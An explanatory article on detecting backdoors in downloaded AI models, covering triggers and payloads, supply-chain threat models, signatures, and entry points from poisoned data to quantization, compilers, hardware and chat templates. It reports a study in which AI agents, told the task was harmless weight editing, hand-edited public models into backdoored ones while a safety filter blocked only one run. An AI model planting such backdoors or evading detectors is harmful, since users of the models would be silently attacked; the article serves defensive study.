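# Detecting backdoors in a downloaded AI model when no earlier step can be trusted

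## What is a backdoored model?

A backdoored model is a neural network that behaves normally unless its input contains a particular feature, in which case it does something an attacker chose in advance. The attacker builds in this behavior before the model reaches its users, who get no hint that it is there. The term "trojan", used in much of the literature, means the same thing as "backdoor".

### Weights, and why people download them

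A neural network is a long calculation whose adjustable numbers are called weights. It takes in an image or text as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by a matrix of weights and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer outputs the answer, such as a probability for each kind of traffic sign or each possible next word. A training program sets the weights by running the network on many examples, measuring how far its answers are from the right ones, and adjusting the weights to shrink the gap. A small network for reading handwritten digits has a few hundred thousand weights, and a mid-sized language model has several billion. Anyone who has the model file can read every weight, but the weights aren't labeled with what they do.

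Developers now usually train a model in two rounds. The first, pretraining, is long and expensive and uses a large, general collection of data. The second, fine-tuning, is shorter and uses a smaller set of examples to fit the model to a particular job. Fine-tuning changes the same numbers that pretraining produced.

People download models because training them is expensive. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described training runs that took weeks on many processors, whereas adapting a finished network took a few hours on a single graphics processor. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that only a few laboratories in the world train the largest general-purpose models. Hugging Face (2026), a company that hosts models for download, counted 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025. Developers unaffiliated with a company or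 institute accounted for 39% of downloads, up from 17% before 2022, and many of them adapt or repackage a model that a bigger organisation pretrained. Alibaba's Qwen models alone had more than 113,000 such derivatives. Several parties may therefore have handled a file on the site before a user downloads it.

### The stop sign

In *BadNets*, the standard example of a backdoor, Gu and colleagues studied whether the person who trains a network could hide an extra rule in it without changing its design. The attacker has to fit two jobs into the weights of one network, reading a traffic sign and overruling that reading if the sign has a sticker. A second network to check for the sticker would make this easy, but the user would notice it.

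The first experiment backdoored a network that reads handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the corner of the image as the signal. The backdoor could make the network read any digit as any other. Across all 90 combinations, the error rate on normal digits never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points.

In one experiment, researchers used 8,612 images of American roads and an ordinary detection network that sorts signs into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They copied some of the training images, pasted a picture about the size of a Post-it note onto the stop signs in the copies, and labelled those signs "speed limit". They then trained the network on the originals and the copies together. This method is called poisoning.

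The sticker is the trigger. The payload is what the network does when the sticker is there, in this case calling a stop sign a speed-limit sign. The attack success rate is the share of stickered stop signs on which that happens, and clean accuracy is the network's accuracy on signs without a sticker. Gu and colleagues tried three stickers:

| Network | Clean accuracy, average | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Attack success rate |
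|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The network lost 0.7 points of accuracy on clean images with the yellow square, none with the flower, and 2.9 with the bomb, so the paper's early figure of "less than 1%" fits two of the three stickers. The averages hide a larger loss on speed-limit signs, where all three backdoored networks did worse than the one without a backdoor, by 12 points in the worst case. A user who could compare the two versions class by class would have had a reason to look closer, but someone who downloads a model rarely has a version without the backdoor.

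The team also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed the sign. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

*Deep Learning Backdoors* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gives the general definition as a formula. Let F be a clean model, G the backdoored one, T the operation that adds the trigger to an input, and R the output the attacker wants. Then G(x) = F(x) for every input x without the trigger, and G(T(x)) = R. Judging by the speed-limit column, real backdoors meet the first condition only roughly.

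The last experiment in *BadNets* matters most to anyone who adapts a downloaded model. The victim retrains the backdoored American network on clean images only, to recognise five kinds of Swedish sign. Following common practice at the time, the victim retrains the final layers from scratch and leaves the earlier ones unchanged. The retrained network looked fine on clean images, with 74.9% accuracy against 72.7% for a Swedish network built from a clean American one. When the signs carried the trigger, its accuracy fell 13.3 points to 61.6%, while the clean network's fell 2.5 points to 70.2%.

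The surviving backdoor was weaker than the original. It caused a general loss of accuracy on triggered signs, while the American attack could produce a chosen wrong label. Gu and colleagues located it in the last of the layers that the victim left unchanged, where three groups of neurons (single units of a layer) were active only when the trigger was present. The 25% drop in the paper's abstract comes from a strengthened version, made by multiplying the input weights of those neurons by 20. This reduced accuracy on triggered signs to 45.1%, but it also lowered clean accuracy to 68.3%.

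In 2017, the most popular source of pretrained image models, the Caffe Model Zoo, listed 39 of them. Twenty-two linked entries had no checksum, the short fingerprint that lets a user confirm that a file arrived unaltered. One well-liked model didn't match its published checksum, and none of the 24 comments under it mentioned this. The mismatch was probably innocent, as the model's author may have updated the file but not the checksum. Even a matching checksum would have proved little, because an attacker who uploads a backdoored model can publish a correct checksum for it.

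### The same thing in a language model

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a text version. A small language model learns during fine-tuning to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong city. In a fraction of the training examples, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes first and the target answer is whatever the user suggested. After training, if a user suggests Quito, the model answers Quito when the phrase is present and Lima otherwise. In backdoors like this one, the attack success rate is close to 100%, while clean accuracy stays at about 88%.

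A backdoor's payload need not be a wrong answer. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes language models that answered the question correctly and then advertised a made-up product. The advertisements were not limited to those in the training data, and often fitted the user's question. TrojAI was a US intelligence research programme that trained over 19,000 models, about half of them with backdoors, to test detectors. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, a model whose developers planted a harmless trigger during pretraining. Nine tokens (words or pieces of words) of Latin switch its output from English to French.

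All of these backdoors went in through training data. An attacker can also use the training code, or edit the finished weights directly.

### Why an accuracy test misses it

The obvious check on a downloaded model is to run it on examples with known answers and count the mistakes. In Gu and colleagues' attack scenario, the user does this with a private test set and accepts the network if its accuracy reaches some target, so the attacker's first goal is to reach that target. The attacker can do this without seeing the test set, as long as it contains none of the stickers that trigger the backdoor.

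Suppose the trigger appears by chance in one input in a million, and the test set has 10,000 inputs. The chance that the test set contains at least one triggered input is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1%. If it contains one, the model gets one extra answer wrong and its measured accuracy drops by 0.01 percentage points. A model with 90% accuracy already makes about 1,000 mistakes on that test set, and nothing distinguishes the extra one from the rest. The user would need about three million labelled inputs for a 95% chance of including the trigger even once.

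One in a million is a high estimate. Gu and colleagues checked that the corner of the image was dark in every normal digit, so none contained their bright-pixel trigger. The trigger "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long, and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 6 × 10^18 sequences of that length. According to Reese and colleagues, random words make a precise trigger, but a reader may notice them. A common phrase passes unnoticed, but an innocent user may type it and set off the backdoor.

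A backdoor affects a model's worst-case behavior, while an accuracy test measures its average performance. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* points out that worst-case guarantees are hard for a user to confirm.

What a user can do beyond such tests depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and read outputs, while white-box access also lets them read the weights and observe the network's internal activity as it runs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines both terms for attackers, and its definition of white-box access includes knowing the training data, which a downloader almost never does. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) assumes that a defender who has downloaded a model can still only query it, on the grounds that such people typically can't compare it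 with the original weights. Many people do only query the models they download, but anyone who has the file can also read the weights and observe the internal activity.

### Four different jobs

"Backdoor detection" is a loose label, and it helps to keep four jobs apart.

Judging a model means deciding whether it contains a backdoor. Someone can judge the traffic-sign network without knowing what the sticker looks like. Finding the trigger means producing the yellow square, or something close enough to work. Anyone who finds a trigger can also judge the model by trying the trigger out. Khilar observes that earlier methods that examine only the weights give a verdict but no trigger. Khilar's own method, applied to the model above, returned "ledger", one of the four pieces of the phrase.

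A filter can flag triggered inputs later, when the model is in use. It checks each image from the car's camera and rejects those that seem to carry a trigger, whether or not anyone has judged the model itself. One such filter, STRIP, blends the incoming image with other images and measures how much the network's answers vary. It relies on the trigger overriding whatever else is in the picture, so answers that hardly change are a warning sign.

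Removing the backdoor means changing the weights until the sticker stops working. Reese and colleagues write that mitigation always sacrifices some clean accuracy. A user who changes the weights of a clean model damages it for nothing, and some of the behaviour may remain in a backdoored one. In one TrojAI evaluation on image classifiers, a simple weight-pruning method reduced the clean accuracy of models that had never had a backdoor to only 51%. The TrojAI report uses "mitigation" for run-time filters as well as for changes to the weights, so a published mitigation score can refer to either.

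Someone deciding whether to run a downloaded model at all needs a judgement of the model itself, which even a good filter or repair method doesn't provide.

### Adversarial examples

A sticker can also fool a model that has no backdoor. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a finished model misclassifies it, often by a change too slight for people to see. The attacker searches for a weakness left by ordinary training and doesn't tamper with the model. Gu and colleagues mention a case from the same year in which another team designed stickers that made a normally trained network misclassify a stop sign. That team had to find a pattern that worked on the existing network, whereas a backdoor attacker chooses the sticker first and trains the network to respond to it, so the sticker can be a plain yellow note.

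Adversarial examples and backdoors also differ in what the attacker must control. In NIST's scheme, an adversarial example requires control only over the inputs to a model in use, while backdoor poisoning also requires control over the training data. Solving one problem would probably not solve the other. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a threat even if someone solved adversarial examples, because neural networks are meant to recognise a property of the input and treat inputs with that property differently.

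A planted backdoor and an ordinary weakness are hard to tell apart from the outside. When American traffic signs carried a yellow square, an honestly trained network's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0%, while that of a network that Gu and colleagues had trained to mislabel any sign with the square fell to 1.3%. That difference is easy to see when the trigger is known, but a detector has to search for a patch that changes the answer. The patch it finds could be a planted trigger, an adversarial example, or a natural backdoor, meaning a trigger-like weakness that the model picked up in honest training. The TrojAI evaluators tried to keep these apart by making their test models as accurate and as resistant to adversarial examples as they reasonably could. False alarms were still a problem throughout the programme, and often the detector had only found a class of inputs that the model was bad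 at.

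## Why does the end user face the hardest detection case?

Much of the end user's difficulty comes from lacking information that other people had earlier and didn't pass on. Anyone with the training data for the traffic-sign network in *BadNets* could have found the yellow square that triggers the backdoor by looking through the pictures. Someone who downloads the finished network has to look for the same backdoor without them.

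### What each party holds

A model can pass through five pairs of hands on its way to use, although one organisation may play several of these roles.

| Party | What they hold | Detection this allows | What they lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collector | Training data and its origins | Searching the data for poisoned examples | Any model to test |
| Trainer | Training data, code, logs, weights, clean samples, and the means to train a reference model | Searching the data, watching the model learn, comparing it with the reference model | Certainty about data from outside |
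| Fine-tuner | Base model, own fine-tuning data, code and logs, weights before and after | Searching the fine-tuning data, comparing the two sets of weights | Pretraining data, code and logs |
| Hosting platform | Uploaded files, including many related models | Scanning files for malware, analysing weights, comparing related uploads | All training data and logs, and usually clean samples |
| End user | One set of finished files, and any inputs they gather themselves | Analysing weights, running the model, searching for triggers | Everything else |

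A defender who has the training set can search it for poisoned examples. *FREEEAGLE* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called SCAn, which separates what identifies the object in each image from how that object varies, then checks whether the variation looks odd in any class. A defender who trains the model can also monitor the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) and the gradients (which determine how training adjusts each weight), as in *IU* (2026). According to *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022), a trainer can also discard suspicious examples or change the training procedure to reduce the effect of poisoned ones.

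A fine-tuner has the model from before and after fine-tuning, but nothing earlier. The victim in the Swedish experiment in *BadNets* wouldn't have found the backdoor by searching their own data, because the backdoor came with the American network.

The platform can inspect only the uploaded files. According to *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026), Hugging Face checks uploads for known malware, code that could run when the file is loaded, and other flaws in the file format and in binaries. These scans cannot detect a backdoor in the weights because it consists of ordinary numbers.

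The end user at least has all the weights and can run the model as often as they like. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) makes the same distinction between a defender who controls training and a recipient who has the parameters of a finished model. Someone who rents a model over the internet has even less access. The auditor in *STEP* (2026), a defence for audio models, sees the model's answers but not its weights or confidence scores. A downloader can do everything that auditor can, so any limit on the downloader also applies to the auditor.

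### Distrust and ignorance

The end user can't trust any earlier step and knows nothing about the trigger, the payload or the method. These are separate problems. A company that trains its own model on web pages doesn't know what phrase a stranger may have planted in them. But it trusts its own training code, so it knows that a stranger's backdoor must have come in through the data, and it has the data. A buyer who distrusts a supplier, on the other hand, might know the trigger from an informer.

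An ordinary downloader doesn't know which kind of attack to look for because they can't trust any earlier step. Each step that a user can trust rules out some attacks. If the trainer is honest, nobody edited the weights by hand during training, and a backdoor can only be something the model learned from poisoned examples. Wang and colleagues' "basic" attacker has to work this way, because they can add examples to the training set but can't see the rest of it or interfere with the training process. Their "advanced" attacker may control the whole training run, which makes more elaborate triggers possible, including ones that differ from image to image. Wang and colleagues consider full control a strong assumption that holds in only a few situations, such as when a customer unknowingly outsources training to an attacker. A downloader is in much the same situation, since a stranger ran the training.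 If every step is in doubt, the user can't rule out any technique or rely on the people who could tell them which one was used.

The user can infer something about how often the trigger appears, but very little about what it looks like. The *TrojAI* page from IARPA, the US intelligence research agency that ran the programme, points out that a trigger must be rare in normal operation, or people would notice the misbehaviour. Ideally, it's also something the attacker can bring about.

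In the strict end-user threat model, the attacker may have controlled the training data, the training code, the weights and everything that came with them, including the documentation and any sample inputs. The user has the files, a computer and whatever inputs they can gather independently. They don't know whether the model has a backdoor, what would trigger it, what it would do or how someone put it in. They also have no model they know to be clean that does the same job.

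Wang and colleagues list nearly the same conditions as five numbered assumptions. They assume the user has no clean model, partly because a user who had one could use it instead. A clean model would also make detection easier, since its scores would show what is normal. They also assume the user can collect a few clean samples of every class, although their detector doesn't need them.

### What published versions give back

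Most papers start from a similar scenario, then add assumptions that make detection easier for the user. *TABOR* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a user who downloads a model or outsources its training, and who sees only the model's output probabilities. The user has no training data and doesn't know the attack method, the target class or the number of backdoors. The malicious developer may change the training procedure in any way.

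But this user also has test samples from the same distribution as the training data, and the trigger has to be a geometric shape or common symbol in the corner of the image. Guo and colleagues argue that real attackers prefer simple triggers because they work reliably, and that a trigger in the middle could cover something important. That may be true of many attackers, but assuming it narrows where the detector has to look. In *BadNets*, the Post-it trigger was on the stop sign, so it could appear anywhere in the road scene that the sign did.

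In *NNoculation*, Veldanda, Liu and colleagues (2021) criticise earlier defences for assuming that the trigger is small and regular, that some neurons respond only to the trigger, or that there is a single target class. Their own defence instead assumes that the user has a small set of clean, correctly labelled images, white-box access to the model, unlimited computing power and, once the model is running, the stream of real inputs.

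Live inputs help the defender a lot, because an attacker who uses the backdoor has to include the trigger in an input. Veldanda and colleagues' repair method reduced the attack success rate to between about 0% and 43% before deployment, depending on the network, and to 3% or less after it had learned from suspicious live inputs. Someone deciding whether to run a model doesn't have those inputs yet. Fu and colleagues object to all methods that rely on them because the user has to deploy the model first, without knowing whether it is safe.

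In *FREEEAGLE*, Fu and colleagues assume a defender who can read the weights but has no data, not even clean samples. This defender maintains a site that shares or sells models, and is not the person who downloads one. Uploads often arrive without test data, and the maintainer may be unable to get any for a task like diagnosing a rare disease. A hospital that downloads the same model might have suitable scans of its own, so an end user can have data that the platform lacks.

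Fu and colleagues still assume some knowledge of the payload, namely that the backdoor makes a classifier choose a wrong label from a fixed list. *MM-BD* makes no assumption about the kind of trigger, but it also needs a classifier, and a backdoor with a sufficiently high attack success rate. These assumptions don't carry over easily to a language model that might, for example, insert an advertisement into an otherwise correct answer.

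TrojAI started from the end user's problem. In the original solicitation, quoted in Nextgov's *IARPA Is Trying Keep Adversaries From Corrupting AI Tools* (2018), officials wrote that an AI's security depends on its entire data and training pipeline, "which may be weak or nonexistent". Reese and colleagues describe a buyer who outsources development and has to check the model on delivery.

The contest evaluators gave teams labelled examples of clean and backdoored models, with 1,000 in the first image round and 12 in a language-model round in 2024. They cut the number to make the test more realistic, and some late rounds came with just one clean and one backdoored model. A real downloader gets no labelled examples. They could train their own, but only with the attacks they thought of, and Wang and colleagues warn that a detector trained this way may fail on a type of trigger it hasn't seen.

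TrojAI also excluded backdoors in a network's architecture, on the grounds that a buyer can compare the design with a published one. This seems reasonable for standard architectures, but it means the programme's attacker had less freedom than the strict threat model allows.

Later papers can repeat such concessions. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) assumes that the defender has some benign images and knows how often each class of object appeared in the training data. The paper justifies this on the grounds that TrojAI supplies this information and that many publishers document the make-up of their training sets. But a malicious publisher has a reason to lie, unlike TrojAI's organisers, who were describing their own test models. *ArcGen* (2025) also follows earlier work in assuming that the defender knows the overall distribution of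 the training data.

### Hashes, signatures and the seller's samples

A digital signature cryptographically ties a file's hash, or checksum, to someone's identity. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, distinguishes three claims that a publisher can sign. An integrity claim identifies the exact file, a provenance claim describes how the publisher made it and from what, and a property claim might report a test score. All three are the publisher's own statements, so a user has to decide whether to trust the publisher before checking the signature. CoSAI also says that signing doesn't inherently guarantee robustness.

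If the trainer signs the model and the user checks the signature, a malicious or hacked hosting site can't change the file without the user noticing. Beyond that, the protection depends on the honesty of those earlier in the supply chain. Google (2025), announcing a signing library developed with partners, promised users a model they can trust "assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised". An end user in the strict case can't assume that. CoSAI adds that consumers can stop trusting a publisher who turns out to have lied, but someone first has to find the backdoor or be harmed by it.

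Google (2023) acknowledged that a signature leaves some questions about a model unanswered, and proposed signed records of how the model was built. Such a record is more reliable than the developer's own word if the computing platform that runs the training produces it. But even an accurate record of which dataset a model was trained on doesn't show that the dataset was clean.

Many users run a quantized copy of the model instead of the file that the original developer signed. Quantizing rounds the weights to fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller computer. As Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, a third party usually makes this copy and can validly sign it even if it contains a backdoor. To catch this, a user would have to repeat the conversion from the original weights and compare hashes.

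Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of GGUF files, a common format for converted copies of models. Of the 198 that qualified, none recorded everything a stranger would need to repeat the conversion, because none described the computing environment. The problem was mostly poor record-keeping, since Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of eight files exactly after working out the missing settings for four of the repositories. But an exact match only clears the person who did the conversion, because an honest conversion of a malicious model also matches.

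Clean samples have the same weakness when they come from the seller. Fu and colleagues describe backdoors that affect only certain classes, so that a sticker changes the label of a stop sign but not of any other sign. A seller who left stop signs out of the sample set could hide such a backdoor from a detector that adds candidate triggers to the samples and checks for wrong answers. The samples help only if the user gathers them independently or can check that they cover every class. Training logs from the seller are also unreliable, because the user can't confirm that they describe the training of the weights being offered.

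### Thompson's compiler

The worry is older than modern neural networks. Ken Thompson, a creator of Unix, showed in his 1983 Turing Award lecture how a program could contain a backdoor even though its source code was clean (*Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson 1984).

Thompson's example was a compiler, the program that turns human-readable source code into a binary that the machine runs. The compiler for the language C was itself written in C, so producing a new compiler required an existing one. Thompson first altered the compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, the resulting program would accept both the correct password and one that Thompson knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have seen this change.

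He therefore added a second alteration, which detected when the compiler was compiling its own source code and put both alterations into the new binary. After compiling this version once, he could delete both alterations from the source code. Each compiler built from the clean source with the altered binary would still have the backdoor.

Thompson concluded that you can't trust code you didn't totally create yourself, and that no amount of checking the source code will protect you. He added that the same trick would be harder to detect at lower levels, such as a processor's microcode. He credited the idea to an Air Force critique of Multics, an earlier operating system.

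A model's weights are like Thompson's binary, and the training data and code are like the source. Even if a seller provided a clean dataset and training script, the weights might have come from something else. Trainers have more to inspect than end users do, but Thompson's moral, taken literally, applies to them too, since they rely on other people's data, software and chips. APL, the Johns Hopkins laboratory that helped to evaluate TrojAI, makes the same point about people who train their own models on outside data.

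Software engineers have since found a partial answer: rebuilding a program independently and comparing the two versions. One countermeasure, from a later doctoral dissertation mentioned in annotations to Thompson's lecture, uses a second compiler to rebuild the suspect one from its source code. Liu and Tsai report that over 96% of packages in Debian, a widely used version of Linux, now come out identical when someone rebuilds them. To do this for a model, a user would need the data, the code and the money for a full training run, which few downloaders have. The rebuilt model would also contain any backdoor in the data.

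Coffee (2004), in *Reflections on Thompsons Reflections*, instead concluded that people should treat important systems as untrustworthy and put independent limits on what they can do. This may also be good advice for model users, but they can't use it to find out whether a model has a backdoor.

### Users who know more

The strict case is too pessimistic for some users, most importantly those who download a fine-tuned version of a well-known model and can also get the original. Reese and colleagues consider an attacker who takes a public model, fine-tunes a backdoor into it and uploads the result under a similar name. They say that knowing the source model makes detection "significantly easier", because fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly and a detector can examine the difference. TrojAI's evaluators trained models from scratch where they could, partly so that detectors couldn't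 make this comparison.

This exception covers many real downloads, because many models on Hugging Face are derivatives of well-known ones. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* assumes that downloaders can't make the comparison, which seems wrong for most of these models. The user does need to know which model is the original, and *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites research that found that such dependencies are often implicit and poorly tracked. If the publisher names the original, the user can check the claim, since the two sets of weights should be close.

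Even when the user can compare the weights with the original model's, they still have to tell a malicious change from an ordinary one, because honest fine-tuning changes the weights too. The comparison also misses any backdoor already in the original, since it is in both sets of weights and cancels out when the user subtracts one from the other. A user who downloads the original itself usually has nothing to compare it with, and so faces the strict case.

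Other users get their models from a company with a reputation to protect, and perhaps a contract that makes it liable. This is a good reason to think the company didn't plant a backdoor itself, but weaker evidence that nobody else did, because the company may have trained on poisoned web pages or employed a saboteur. Reese and colleagues cite a news report that a ByteDance intern allegedly sabotaged the company's model training.

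Accountability makes a backdoor less likely, but it doesn't make one easier to find in the file. It could help with detection if the company let an outside auditor examine its training data and logs. The auditor could then use most of the detection methods available to a trainer, but the user would have to trust the auditor and trust that the records belong to the model they downloaded.

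## What can an attacker do who controls every earlier step?

An attacker who controls every earlier step can choose where to put a backdoor, and will probably choose a place the user won't check. The first attacks, such as *BadNets*, entered through the training data. Researchers have since built backdoors that enter at almost every stage between the data and the chip that runs the model. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) maps these stages and records where a defender might see each published attack. The table lists the main entry points, including some from later work.

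| Entry point | What the attacker changes | Check that this defeats |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Some examples or their labels | Accuracy tests on clean inputs |
| Training code | The error measure, or the order of the examples | Searching the training data |
| Weights | Numbers in the finished file | Searching the data and auditing the code |
| Architecture | Layers and the connections between them | Discarding the weights and retraining |
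| Compiler | The program that runs the model, or weights that misbehave once compiled | Tests before compilation |
| Number format | Weights that misbehave once rounded | Tests at full precision |
| Hardware | Weights that give different answers on different chips | Tests on another chip |
| The user's own fine-tuning | Weights that misbehave after further training | Tests before fine-tuning |
| Packaged files | Text or programs that come with the weights | Any analysis of the weights |

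### Training data and training code

*Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, by Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, distinguishes data poisoning, as in *BadNets*, from code poisoning. In code poisoning, the attacker alters the training program so that it produces a backdoored model from an ordinary dataset.

Clifford and colleagues describe two attacks of this kind. One uses a malicious loss function and needs no knowledge of the data. The other changes only the order in which the network sees clean examples, so inspecting every image in the dataset would reveal nothing wrong. Reordering was much less reliable than *BadNets*. Its attack success rate averaged 45% and ranged from 16% to 91%, while *BadNets* averaged 93%. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different networks and datasets.

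### Editing the weights

In both cases the network still learns its backdoor through training. In 2022, Hong and colleagues showed that an attacker can instead edit the weights of a trained, backdoor-free network by hand. They strengthened neurons that the network hardly used, making them respond to the trigger and push the network towards the attacker's answer. On four image datasets and four network designs, the attack succeeded at least 96% of the time, and accuracy on images without the trigger fell by at most about three percentage points. The attacker didn't need access to the training data, only a few similar images.

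An audit of the original data and code would find nothing, because neither was tampered with. The attack also evaded many defences against poisoning. Poisoned training often has side effects that a detector can look for, whereas an attacker who sets the weights directly can test each edit against a known detector and adjust it. Hong and colleagues therefore expect that no defence will ever be complete, just as no program can find and remove every malicious fragment in a software binary. This is an argument by analogy, although cryptographers have proved a related result for some specially constructed networks. Hong and colleagues suggest that a hired trainer should supply a cryptographic proof that it did the computation honestly.

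In 2022 this was work for specialists. By November 2026, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues could give it to AI agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 (*TrojanMaxxing*, 2026). The targets were five public models that take both images and text, three that screen images for unsafe content and two that read documents. The researchers told the agents what the backdoor should do, and banned them from training the model or running an automated search. The agents had to work out both the trigger and the edits.

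With the trigger present, the screening models rated as safe 93–100% of the images they would otherwise have rejected. The document readers gave the attacker's chosen answer, "1337", in 78–100% of cases. Performance on clean inputs hardly changed. The trigger altered each pixel by at most four brightness levels, a change people can't see, and the edits changed no more than 0.023% of a model's weights. Each successful run cost less than $30. The researchers had presented the task as harmless weight editing. Anthropic's safety filters blocked one run, but the other seven produced backdoored models.

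In the same paper, Dabholkar and colleagues gave another agent read-only access to the weights, with no clean copy, no sample inputs and no permission to run the model. It identified every backdoored model as edited and every clean one as unedited. An end user has everything this auditor had. However, the test covered only a handful of models, the backdoored ones were all edited by the same method, and the attacking agents weren't trying to get past an auditor. The auditor relied partly on finding unusually large weights in a few layers. Hong and colleagues had already kept their edited weights within each layer's normal range to avoid standing out this way, and a future attacker could do the same.

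### Changing the architecture

Retraining a model from scratch removes any backdoor stored in its weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) describes a backdoor in the network's design instead, made by changing one layer and connecting it directly to the input image. This backdoor remains even if a user retrains all the weights on their own data, as long as they keep the design.

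They compared this attack with the two older kinds, using a small checkerboard as the trigger. The accuracy figures are for a task with ten classes, where random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with trigger | Backdoor after fine-tuning | Backdoor after full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% | – | – |
| *BadNets* | 81.2% | 10.1% | Fades slowly | Gone |
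| Handcrafted | 77.0% | 19.6% | Gone after one pass through the data | Gone |
| Architectural | 80.2% | 10.0% | Remains | Remains |

In the fine-tuning test, the user adapted a model for German traffic signs to Belgian ones. The handcrafted backdoor did badly, although Hong and colleagues had designed theirs to resist fine-tuning. The results may differ because the networks were different or because the task changed.

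An attacker whose backdoor must survive full retraining doesn't know what the new weights will be, so the trigger can make the model fail but can't make it give a particular wrong answer. The design also needs a path from the raw image to a late layer, which an inspector can look for. Comparing the architecture with a published one, as TrojAI's organisers assumed a buyer would, isn't a perfect check. Bober-Irizar and colleagues point out that even well-known designs circulate in several slightly different versions, so a clean model may not match the published one either.

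### Backdoors that appear after the download

The attacks described so far leave a working backdoor in the model the user receives. Others depend on something that happens when the user prepares the model for use.

One such step is compilation. A neural network compiler turns a model into a fast program for a particular kind of chip. In *ImpNet*, Clifford and colleagues describe a malicious compiler that adds code to check each input for a trigger. The attacker doesn't alter the data, weights or architecture. The backdoor worked every time and had no effect on clean inputs. Its image trigger was one of 2^300 possible patterns, far too many to search. Its text trigger, a particular spacing of the word "and", didn't occur in Wikipedia. In one compiled model, they found about 600 extra lines in a function of 12,000. They considered such code generally infeasible to find without knowing the exact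 attack. The attack matters most to people who download a model that somebody else has already compiled.

An attacker can also exploit a compiler that nobody has tampered with. Computers round the result of each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and compilers reorder additions to save time. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured differences of about one part in a million or less. They built models that magnify these differences when a trigger is present. Before compilation, the trigger did nothing and four detectors found no backdoor, but the trigger worked every time after an official, unmodified compiler had compiled the models.

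Chen and colleagues also searched 100 popular models on Hugging Face for inputs whose predicted label changes after an honest compiler processes the model, and found some for 31 of them. Nobody had planted these weaknesses. The search started from inputs on which the model's two highest scores were nearly tied, so the result shows that small changes from compilation can change the label when the scores are close, not that the 31 models are dangerous.

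The rounding in quantization makes larger changes. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) showed that a language model can seem harmless at full precision but misbehave once a user quantizes it. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Egashira, Staab and colleagues extended the attack to the more complicated rounding used in GGUF files. They tested three language models and nine number formats. In one scenario, quantization raised the rate of insecure code by 88.7 percentage points.

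*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) points out that tests at the original precision never activate a backdoor triggered by quantization. The attacker may not need to supply the main model. In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026), the attacker supplies only an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights that a user adds to a trusted model. The attacker doesn't know which quantization settings the user will choose.

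Even identical weights in the same format can give different answers on different chips. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) report a calculation whose exact answer is 1, but one Nvidia chip returned 0.99999994 and another 0.99999905. They altered image classifiers so that a picture of their choice received one label on one chip and a different label on another. This worked in roughly 94% of attempts or more for every pair of chips whose calculations differed. A user who tests a model on a cheap chip and then runs it on an expensive one could miss the backdoor.

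This attack is much narrower than a sticker that works on any stop sign, because the attacker has to choose the pictures in advance, and the method became ineffective with more than four. The backdoors were also fragile, and at most 6% still worked after one step of fine-tuning on clean data.

CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) describes a version for language models. The security company says that when someone typed "hello Mr Andersen", a coding assistant opened the Calculator application if the model was running on a Mac, but only replied politely if it was running on an Nvidia A100. The weight files on both machines had matching hashes. This is a company's account of its own demonstration on two machines. The experiments by Möller and colleagues are better evidence that the effect is real, but they cover only image classifiers.

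Fine-tuning weakened or removed the older backdoors in the table above, but it activates the one in *Dormant Backdoor*, which Li, Wang and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. They planted it in an image model using public pictures, without access to the user's data or knowledge of the user's task. The trigger worked on fewer than 1% of images before fine-tuning and on more than 99% after fine-tuning on any of five other datasets. When the researchers varied the fine-tuning method and settings, the rate never fell below 94%.

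The model passed all seven defences the team tried, while a *BadNets* model failed all seven. According to the paper, this is because these defences look for a backdoor that is already active. If so, running them again after fine-tuning might work better, because the backdoor would be active by then.

### Files packed with the weights

A language model usually comes with a chat template, a small program that arranges the conversation into the text the model reads. An attacker can add a few lines to the template that insert a hidden instruction whenever the user's message contains a certain phrase. This leaves the honest developer's weights unchanged, so an analysis of the weights would correctly find nothing wrong, even though the package has a backdoor.

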